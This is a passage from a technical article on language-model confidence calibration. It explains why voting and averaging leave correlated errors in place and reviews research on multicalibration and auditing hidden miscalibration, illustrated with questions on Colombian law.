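$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[y \mid v] - v\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[s \mid v] - v\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[y - s \mid v]\bigr|.$$

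Unlabelled questions are enough to make the first term on the right small. Zollo and colleagues prove that their method does this as the number of questions grows, provided that the new questions come from the same distribution. The second term is the difference between how often the model repeats its answers and how often they are right, so measuring it requires the right answers. If the model states 80% confidence in its answers on Colombian law and would repeat them 80% of the time, but only 44% are right, the first term is zero and the second is 36 points.

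## Why repeated sampling and majority votes leave systematic error in place

Suppose a lawyer asks a model the same question 15 times and keeps the most common answer. Suppose also that the samples are independent and that every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer. If each sample has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority is right only about 5% of the time, compared with 30% if she asks once.

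With more samples, these figures approach 100% and zero, because the majority answer is increasingly likely to be the one the model gives most often. She can't tell from the vote count which case she is in. A typical result in either case is about 11 votes to 4, and the majority may be right or wrong.

Voting fails in the second case only because the wrong answers coincide. If the model is still right 30% of the time but its mistakes are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each one gets about 10% of the votes. The right answer then wins about two-thirds of the time, with ties broken at random.

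Most domains contain some questions the model usually gets right and others it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.7 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, and that it always gives the same wrong answer when it misses a given question. A single sample is then right 54% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 samples is right 59% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, voting lowers accuracy from 46% to 41%. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, which is 60% in the first domain and 40% in the second.

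### Averages of correlated estimates

When the answers are numbers, a user can average them instead of counting votes. Suppose $n$ estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

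Averaging more estimates shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of the variance of one estimate.

| Number of estimates | Independent ($r = 0$) | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.77$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging them reduces the typical size of the random error by 8%, compared with 42% for three independent models. If all the estimates are also too high by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that bias.

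### The same wrong answer in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models repeat a mistake. For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer, which it builds by choosing the most probable word at every step, and 15 answers sampled with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.5). They counted a mistake as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

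Nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters were tested on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes. The mistakes themselves may differ between models, because a larger model may correct some of a smaller one's self-consistent errors but settle on a wrong answer to questions where the smaller one gave varying answers.

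The definition excludes many errors that a vote cannot fix. If a model's greedy answer is wrong and each sample repeats it with probability 0.9, all 15 samples repeat it only about 21% of the time, but the majority is wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether various signals could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. One was semantic entropy, which sorts several samples into groups by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table gives the AUROC of four signals for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

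| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own check of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This result is almost true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for agreement among the samples, so a signal based on agreement scores them at least as highly as most right answers. The drop in the other signals is more informative, since the selection did not use them directly. The classifier held up best, but it was trained on answers already checked for correctness.

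Agreement is still useful on average, as its high AUROC on the other errors shows. How much it tells a user depends on how often wrong answers are unanimous too. Suppose 44% of a model's answers on Colombian law are right, and its samples are unanimous on 90% of the questions it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. When the lawyer sees 15 identical answers, the chance that they are right is

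$$\frac{0.44 \times 0.9}{0.44 \times 0.9 + 0.56 \times 0.6} \approx 54\%.$$

That is only ten points higher than before she asked 15 times. She also needs checked answers to learn the 60% figure, and without it she might easily treat unanimous answers as near-proof.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model may repeat a mistake because it never learned the right answer, but Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) show in *HACK* that models also make confident mistakes about facts they can state correctly. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it answered a plainly worded question correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with random sampling. They then asked the question again with different text in front of it, such as an instruction to be accurate, a hesitant request for help or a story about two students with deliberate typing errors.

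Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters now got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

Between 9% and 43% of these mistakes were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence. Simhi and colleagues counted a mistake as confident if the model's confidence exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Such mistakes are a small share of all answers. For example, if a model gets 5% of known questions wrong and is confident in a fifth of those mistakes, it is confidently wrong on 1% of known questions.

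The test of knowledge is also fairly lenient. A model that samples the right answer 90% of the time will give it five times in a row in 59% of attempts, so the model may recall some "known" facts less reliably than the label suggests.

The confident mistakes recurred under different wordings more often than expected by chance. On one question set, Mistral made a confident mistake under both of two wordings for an average of 41% of the questions where it made one under either. The overlap was 14% for random selections of the same number of mistakes. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern with other wordings and also finds confident mistakes in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

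Rewording a question can therefore expose a mistake that repeating it would not, since the models had answered the plain versions correctly. But rewording is not a dependable check. If the two sets of mistakes are the same size, an overlap of 41% means about 58% of the confident mistakes made under one wording recur under the other.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Asking several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

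| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | mostly 10 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if they chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Much of the difference between the two agreement rates comes from the number of options. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, agreement is 40% on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face.

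The chance figures assume that all the wrong options are equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the mistakes and the others 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Tempting options may therefore account for a good part of the 60%. This affects how we explain the agreement, but a majority vote fails under either explanation.

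Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. One likely reason is that better models avoid the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on the hardest or most misleading questions. A user who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less diversity than she expects.

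The correlation of 0.77 in the earlier table comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and 0.77 is the correlation between two models' errors, averaged across pairs of models. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes had probably been in the training data.

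All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 points, so the average of their forecasts is about 11 points too high even if their other errors cancel. Based on the published figures, this average would have a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best single model, Claude, and 0.084 for the human crowd on Metaculus.

Spiro concludes that the models function as "a single oracle with noise". But the correlation overstates their similarity, because both errors include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on events of which half happen. Their forecasts have nothing in common, yet their errors have a correlation of

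$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86,$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 that of the forecasts. The figure of 0.77 therefore shows correctly how little averaging would reduce the models' squared error, but part of what remains is the unpredictability of the events.

The crowd's Brier score implies that unpredictability adds at most 0.084, on average, to the models' error variances and covariances. Subtracting that much would still leave a correlation of about 0.5, so the models do share a substantial amount of misjudgement or ignorance, though less than the original correlation of 0.77 suggests.

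### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal specialists reviewed them. On the 305 questions with four options, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

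That figure is hard to interpret because Manrique and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it and do not adjust it for chance. It may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%, and two models that picked wrong options at random would average 67%. The figure is not directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

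The vote is stronger evidence. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, or about 19 more questions. Fifteen models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 98% by voting, even if every question had only one wrong option.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. Voting would probably have helped someone who didn't know which model was best, though someone who had checked enough answers to identify the best model would have done better to use it alone.

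They also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively "know" the answers. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is no evidence of collective knowledge.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the questions themselves. Of the ten hardest, two concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, one contained a misprint, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. If none of the models had seen that ruling, taking a majority vote could not supply it.

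### Why another comparison found little overlap

Tan and colleagues found much less agreement between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% on Helm because the two measure different things.

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted all the questions on which Qwen repeated a mistake, including those that Llama, a model five times as large, got right. They also required Llama to repeat the same mistake in every sample. As an invented example, suppose Llama is wrong on 40% of those questions, gives Qwen's wrong answer on 60% of the ones it gets wrong, and repeats that answer in every sample on 40% of the ones where the two match. The overlap is then $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 9.6\%$, even though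 the models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. The two results could therefore both be true of the same pair of models.

The question format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer by chance. On Helm, a model that errs has only three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, so two models would rarely give the same wrong answer by accident. An overlap of 9.6% is small but probably far above chance.

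Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between two models' mistakes in free-form answers about facts that both models knew. Both models missed only 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one of them missed. Independent mistakes at rates of 5% to 10% would give an overlap of about 3% to 5%. The comparison leaves out misconceptions common to both models, because it includes only questions that both had already answered correctly.

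A second model is therefore a better check on slips in free-form answers than on widespread misconceptions or tempting multiple-choice options. Tan and colleagues added a classifier that uses a second model's internal states. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87, but the classifier again had to be trained on checked answers.

### Errors that vary more with longer reasoning

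Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, and random error may matter more on longer tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked one fixed model each question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into squared bias and variance. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence".

The squared-error version of the measure is the easiest to follow. Each answer counts as 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others, and the error is half the squared distance from the right answer. The table applies this version to the voting examples.

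| How the model answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share | Majority or most common of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70%, one wrong answer 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% | 95% |
| Right 30%, one wrong answer 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% | 5% |
| Right 30%, seven wrong answers 10% each | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 60% | about 67% |
| Always the same wrong answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

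The share of error due to variance differs from the share of mistakes that a vote can fix. In the second row, averaging many samples would remove the variance and reduce the error from 0.70 to 0.49, but the most common answer would still be wrong. In the first row, a vote usually gives the right answer despite some bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. Their main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic measure of error, but the squared measure gave similar results.

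Variance made up more of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the samples for each science question at the median length. Variance made up more of the error in the longer samples than in the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. The same was true of programming attempts with more steps. This is fairly good evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, though it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation.

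As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance tended to rise, but the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved at every level of difficulty, so a larger variance share did not mean more errors.

Errors can become more consistent as a model improves. Suppose a small model is right half the time on 20 questions, with one fixed wrong answer to each, and always gives the same wrong answer to another five. Its total error is $10 + 5 = 15$, of which variance contributes $20 \times 0.25 = 5$, or 33%. A larger model is still right only half the time on four of the 20 questions, always right on the other 16, and still wrong every time on the other five. Its total error is 7, of which variance contributes 1, or 14%. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on short factual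 questions, where varying errors became rarer as model size increased but repeated errors did not.

Hägele and colleagues also tested averaging directly, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected for independent samples, but the bias did not change.

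A majority vote over repeated samples can correct an error when the right answer is still the model's most common one, which is plausible when a long calculation goes wrong at a different step in each attempt. Voting is harder to use when a model acts in the world, because a vote cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent. If the model has learned the wrong time limit for an appeal in Colombia and gives it in most samples, more samples will only make a lawyer who relies on them more certain of the wrong deadline.

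## Finding and correcting errors in a particular domain

A lawyer who checks 100 of the model's answers against the law can discover that only 44 are right, and can then correct the model's confidence on that subject. Sampling the model more times will not reveal that a deadline it gives is wrong. The correction is fairly simple when someone already suspects a problem in a domain and has checked answers from it. It is harder when nobody knows which inputs belong together, and harder still when there are no answers to check.

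### Correcting groups that someone has named

Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, applies the calibration condition to every group in a chosen collection. If $g(x) = 1$ means that input $x$ belongs to group $g$, a perfectly multicalibrated model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v,\ g(x) = 1\,] = v$$

for every group $g$ in the collection and every confidence $v$. The groups may overlap, so a question on Colombian tax can belong to both "Colombian law" and "tax". The 2017 paper proves that an approximately multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

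In practice, testers accept some error. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use the condition

$$K(g) = \sum_v \Pr[\,p(x) = v \mid g\,]\,(v - u)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)},$$

where $u$ is the accuracy on the group's inputs with confidence $v$, $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all inputs, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Dividing by the share makes the condition lenient towards small groups. In the running example, Colombian law has $K = 0.36^2 = 0.13$ and a share of 0.1, so the model passes if $\alpha$ is 0.013 or more. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group that makes up 0.1% of the inputs passes even if the model is completely certain and always wrong. A company that cares about a rare domain should therefore look at $K$ for that domain directly.

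The usual way to achieve multicalibration is to correct a model's confidence step by step:

1. For every group and every confidence $v$, calculate the accuracy $u$ on the inputs in that group with that confidence.
2. Multiply $(v - u)^2$ by the share of all inputs that this affects.
3. Where the result is largest, replace $v$ with $u$.
4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the amount calculated in step 2. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

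Suppose a tester runs this on the 900 general and 100 legal questions, with "all questions" and "Colombian law" as the groups and a tolerance of 0.001.

| Correction | Drop in Brier score | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (everything at 80%) | – | 0.1600 |
| Colombian law: 80% → 44% | $0.1 \times 0.36^2 = 0.0130$ | 0.1470 |
| Remaining questions at 80% → 84% | $0.9 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0014$ | 0.1456 |

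The "all questions" group needs no correction at first, because its accuracy is exactly 80%. Once confidence on the legal questions is lowered to 44%, only the general questions remain at 80%, and the model's underconfidence on them becomes visible. The two corrections remove all the grouping loss in this example. If the tester had listed only Colombian law, the process would have stopped after the first correction and left the model underconfident by 3.6 points overall.

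Corrections are made in steps because groups can overlap. Suppose the model answers 100 tax questions with 80% confidence, and gets right 10 of the 25 about Colombia and 65 of the 75 about other countries. It is overconfident by 5 points on tax as a whole. After the correction for Colombian law, only the tax questions about other countries are still at 80%, and on those the model is underconfident by about 7 points. Their confidence needs to rise, but a separate correction for tax would have lowered it.

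These corrections change the model's confidence but not its answers, so it still gets 56 of the 100 legal questions wrong. Its overall AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.61 because it now gives legal answers less confidence than general ones. But it gives all 100 legal answers the same 44% confidence, so the lawyer can't use that number to tell which ones are wrong and has to check them all.

### The cost in checked answers

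With 100 checked answers, the estimate of 44% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56 / 100} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 34% to 54%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 600 answers.

A rough correction of a large error is still much better than none. On average, replacing $v$ with an accuracy estimated from $n$ answers lowers the Brier score on new questions only if the squared gap is larger than $u(1-u)/n$. A handful of answers would be enough for the 36-point gap on Colombian law, but the 4-point gap on general questions requires more than 84.

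Trying many groups at once is riskier, because even randomly chosen groups differ a little in accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 random groups of ten answers, setting each group's confidence to its own accuracy would lower the Brier score by about 0.016 on those answers but raise it by the same amount on new ones. A tester should therefore judge any correction on answers that were not used to make it.

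The example also requires unusually few test answers, because the model gives every answer the same confidence. If its confidences fell into ten bands, testing 100 answers in each would require 1,000 answers for Colombian law alone. The tester could instead lower every confidence in the domain by the same amount. This requires far fewer answers but assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the same in every band.

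### Whether calibrated models need this correction

The main objection to worrying about hidden errors comes from Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), who found in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that models that are well calibrated overall also tend to be fairly well calibrated by group. They trained more than 1,000 models on five tables of data on subjects such as income, credit and medical visits, and ran multicalibration algorithms over 40,000 times. For each table they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married and over 60". For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, correcting by group brought little or no benefit on four of the five tables. On the fifth, which held mortgage data, it lowered the worst group's calibration error by 3 to 7 points. Some other kinds of model were badly calibrated to begin with, and ordinary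 recalibration that ignored the groups often helped them nearly as much as correcting by group.

If a model is overconfident about a group that it can identify from its inputs, lowering its confidence there reduces its training loss. Training therefore tends to remove such errors when the group is common in the training data.

On the medical data, a neural network had a calibration error of 2.4 points overall but 8.6 in its worst group. The best group correction reduced the worst group's error only to 7.6, a change within the noise. Part of the 8.6 is probably due to chance, since the whole dataset had only about 11,000 records.

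The results on text and images were less reassuring. One group-based algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six tests, in one case from 7 points to 2, but a method that doesn't use the groups sometimes did better. On a set of online comments, the group-based algorithm reduced the worst group's error from 6.0 points to 4.3, while isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that uses only the confidence, reduced it to 3.2. On Amazon reviews, the group-based algorithm did better, with an error of 4.7 points compared with 7.8 for isotonic regression.

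*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The user lists features, such as age and country, instead of groups. A series of small decision trees then uses these features and the model's forecasts to learn where the forecasts are wrong. The method corrects the forecasts, repeats the process on the corrected ones, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

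They tested it on logistic regression across 11 datasets, with groups defined as in Hansen and colleagues' study. The measure of error in the worst group fell by 54% on average, compared with 16% for isotonic regression. This measure divides the error by its chance variation, so the same error counts for more in a larger dataset. For a group with 80% accuracy, a one-point gap is about 0.8 standard errors in 1,000 records and 25 in a million. The largest dataset had over three million records, while Hansen and colleagues' tables had at most 200,000. Some of the errors that the method removed may therefore have been real but too small to matter, which may be why the result seems to contradict the earlier finding that logistic regression had little to gain.

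The results from Meta's own systems are stronger evidence. In live tests on 27 models that already used a standard recalibration, the new method did significantly better on 24. On another platform, it lowered the expected calibration error of 86% of 120 models, although the median improvement in log loss, another measure of forecast error, was only 1.4%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and traced most of those cases to data setup mistakes, such as using training and test sets from clearly different populations. The tests show that the models hadn't used all the useful information in the features, but because they measured overall performance, they don't show how large the errors were in particular groups.

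Group-based correction may also help language models that act as judges. In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), it matched or beat two standard recalibration methods on every dataset, both in accuracy and in calibration within groups. The choice of features mattered because a judge's bias towards longer responses depends on how the two responses being judged compare, and grouping similar cases is unlikely to isolate that bias.

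Hansen and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to expect large hidden errors when a model is used on data like its training data. It is weaker evidence about a language model answering questions on Colombian law. The largest model they tested had 90 million parameters, and each model was trained on the same task it was tested on. A general-purpose assistant may have seen little Colombian law in training, and may not have been rewarded for stating its confidence accurately on that subject.

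### Finding groups that nobody has named

A tester who doesn't know which groups to check can search for them. The method of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar starts from the error on each checked answer, which is its confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, or simply its confidence if it is wrong. These individual errors are very noisy, so the method averages them over similar inputs:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(p_i - y_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

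Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that maps each input to a point in space, and $K$ gives more weight to nearby inputs. A positive $\hat d(x)$ means the model is overconfident on inputs like $x$.

The network learns which inputs count as "similar" by arranging them to maximize the average of $\hat d(x)^2$. This separates overconfident regions from underconfident ones. The running example shows why this works and how it can fail.

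| How the network places the 1,000 questions | Average of $\hat d^2$ |
|---|---|
| All mixed together | 0 |
| Legal and general questions apart | 0.0144 |
| Every question by itself | 0.16 |

In the second row, the network has found the real difference between the subjects. In the third row, each average contains only one answer, so the network has just memorised which answers were wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore penalise inputs with too few neighbours and choose the settings by how well the corrections work on separate data. On their artificial dataset with three clusters, the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

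They then applied the method to 48 combinations of twelve models and four benchmarks, which covered medical exams, general knowledge and human preferences between two replies. In 18 combinations, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions the method found was at least 6 points higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test inputs on average. The difference was smaller in the other 30 combinations, which fits Hansen and colleagues' view that large hidden errors are far from universal.

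A search can find errors that a benchmark's own categories miss. The preference benchmark divides its questions into helpfulness and harm, but checking Qwen3-8B on those two groups did not reveal the opposing errors that the search found. Correcting the model's confidence by region reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions across the benchmarks. Standard recalibration improved overall calibration but often worsened it on inputs where it had been good.

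In several model families, the errors varied more between inputs in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models improve unevenly across subjects. All the models were base models, chosen for their wider range of confidences, so the results may not hold for assistants. The method also finds a region on a map without naming its subject, such as "Colombian law", so someone still has to read the questions there to work out what they have in common.

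### Auditing small pockets of similar cases

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, instead form "pockets" of cases that are alike in the features that predict the outcome, without using the audited model's errors. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome, and treat two cases as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch. Because the pockets don't depend on the audited model, a tester can use the same ones to compare several models.

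The audit finds pockets in one part of the data and tests them on another, so a chance pattern in the first part is not counted as evidence of an error. Each pocket needs at least 100 test cases and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected cases of each outcome. The audit also widens the margin of error to allow for the number of pockets. Without this adjustment, 20 independent tests of accurate pockets at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

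Modenesi and colleagues audited a well-known American algorithm for selecting patients for extra care, using synthetic data based on the records behind it. They converted its score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36. But the predictions averaged 0.78 too low in a group of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of the data, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in each of the four healthier groups.

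The pockets also helped to explain why the score's error differed between Black and White patients. Part of the difference arose because the hypertension pocket, where the score was too low for both groups, held 49% of Black patients' records but only 33% of White patients' records. Within that pocket, the shortfall was also 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting the pocket as a whole would have fixed the first problem but not the second.

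A second audit tested APACHE IVa, which predicts deaths in intensive care, on data from hospitals that were not used to form the pockets.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% |

The score predicted nearly the same average risk for the last two pockets, but one had more than twice the death rate of the other. Multiplying every prediction by 8.1/11.0 would correct the overall total but would lower the moderate-risk prediction to 4.2%, further from the actual death rate. Modenesi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they added it after seeing the test data. The result for low-risk patients would meet the stricter threshold that their simulations suggest, but the result for ventilated patients would not.

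The audit works better for some kinds of error than for others. Modenesi and colleagues planted errors in simulated data and compared their method with other ways of grouping cases. Their method was the best in 12 of 15 scenarios with small errors, but with larger errors it won 8 and lost 6. It did badly when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, where a method that learned from the model's own errors did better.

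The audit may find no error in a pocket because there was too little data to detect one, so it reports how large an error it can rule out. For a second mortality model, it could rule out an average error of more than 1.1 points in the low-risk pocket. That is much more informative than "no error found", although errors in opposite directions could still cancel within the pocket.

### Using the model's written reasoning

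Even after a model's confidence is calibrated by topic, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata found an example in Qwen3-8B's answers to general-knowledge questions. They first calibrated its confidence by topic, then looked at new answers on computer security with 70–80% confidence. These seemed well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers, which had almost the same confidence.

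The published percentages imply that the less accurate group had 34 answers, 17 of them right. The 41-point difference between the groups is more than four standard errors, so it would be unlikely to occur by chance if the groups had been chosen in advance. However, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata chose this topic and confidence band as an illustration, so a typical difference may be smaller.

The full results are better evidence. Fedorova and colleagues had another language model answer a list of questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. They used its responses to define groups and ran the correction algorithm on four benchmarks. The table gives the Brier score on new answers.

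| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Features of the reasoning were more useful than the topic on three benchmarks, where adding the topic barely helped, but the topic was more useful on PopQA. The reasoning features also improved calibration within topics, even without any information about the topic. The same signs of doubt seem to accompany mistakes in many subjects, so they might help in a subject with few checked answers.

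The method requires only that features of the written reasoning are associated with errors, even if the reasoning doesn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer. That association could change with a new model or domain. Corrections learned on one benchmark transferred well to others, but each worked best on the benchmark it was learned on. The evidence comes from one small open model, and all the corrections depended on checked answers.

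### Errors that these methods miss

*Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) points out that multicalibration places no requirement on inputs outside the chosen groups. A search can find more groups to include, but it depends on the available features and on having enough similar cases. If the model is wrong mainly about laws that changed last year, and neither the questions nor the test records contain dates, no grouping by subject will separate those errors cleanly.

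Even for named groups, some measures are impossible to test. One natural measure is a model's distance from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated one. Derhake and colleagues construct a case where this distance is zero if a certain true probability has one exact value, but more than 0.2 if it differs from that value at all. No finite number of checked answers can distinguish these two possibilities. Derhake and colleagues also propose a smoothed version of the measure that avoids this problem, so the result limits the choice of measure more than it limits testing in general.

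A broader group can also hide a domain that has no test cases. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on "law" using 500 questions on French and German law. The model may then be well calibrated on those questions, and a report that it is "calibrated on law" would be accurate for them, but the test would contain no evidence about Colombian law.

Faulty reference answers are more misleading, because the domain appears to have been tested. Suppose the model gets 44 of the 100 Colombian questions right, but the answer key is wrong on 20 questions. If the key's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model might answer nine of those 20 correctly and be marked wrong, and be marked right on two others because it happened to make the same mistake as the key. Its score would be $44 - 9 + 2 = 37$, seven points too low.

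Suppose the answer key comes from the same outdated textbook the model learned from, or from another language model with the same misconceptions. The model gives the same wrong answer as the key on all 20 questions, so the test marks those answers as right.

| Answer key | Model's score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44% | 44% |
| 20 mistakes, unrelated to the model's | 37% | 44% |
| 20 mistakes, all shared with the model | 64% | 44% |

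In the last case, the correction algorithm would set the model's confidence to 64%, and the reliability diagram would look perfect. More questions from the same source would only make the tester more certain of the wrong figure. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high and the reference weight used to check it is 2 kg lighter than its label, the scale will show the labelled weight and seem accurate.

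The original care algorithm had a fault of this kind. Its predictions of patients' care costs were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. But Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, so the score understated their needs. Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit against recorded costs could not have detected this. Their audit could detect it only because the data also included a count of illnesses.

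Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata suggest that a language model might supply missing reference answers, but advise caution because its judgements may differ from people's. Different models also often make the same mistakes, which is another reason for caution. Testers can look for these shared mistakes by having an expert check some of the answers that the test marked right, since reviewing only the apparent failures would miss them. In the example, 20 of the 64 answers marked right are wrong, so a random sample of ten would include at least one wrong answer 98% of the time. The expert has to use an independent source, such as the current text of the law.

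### What to do without checked answers

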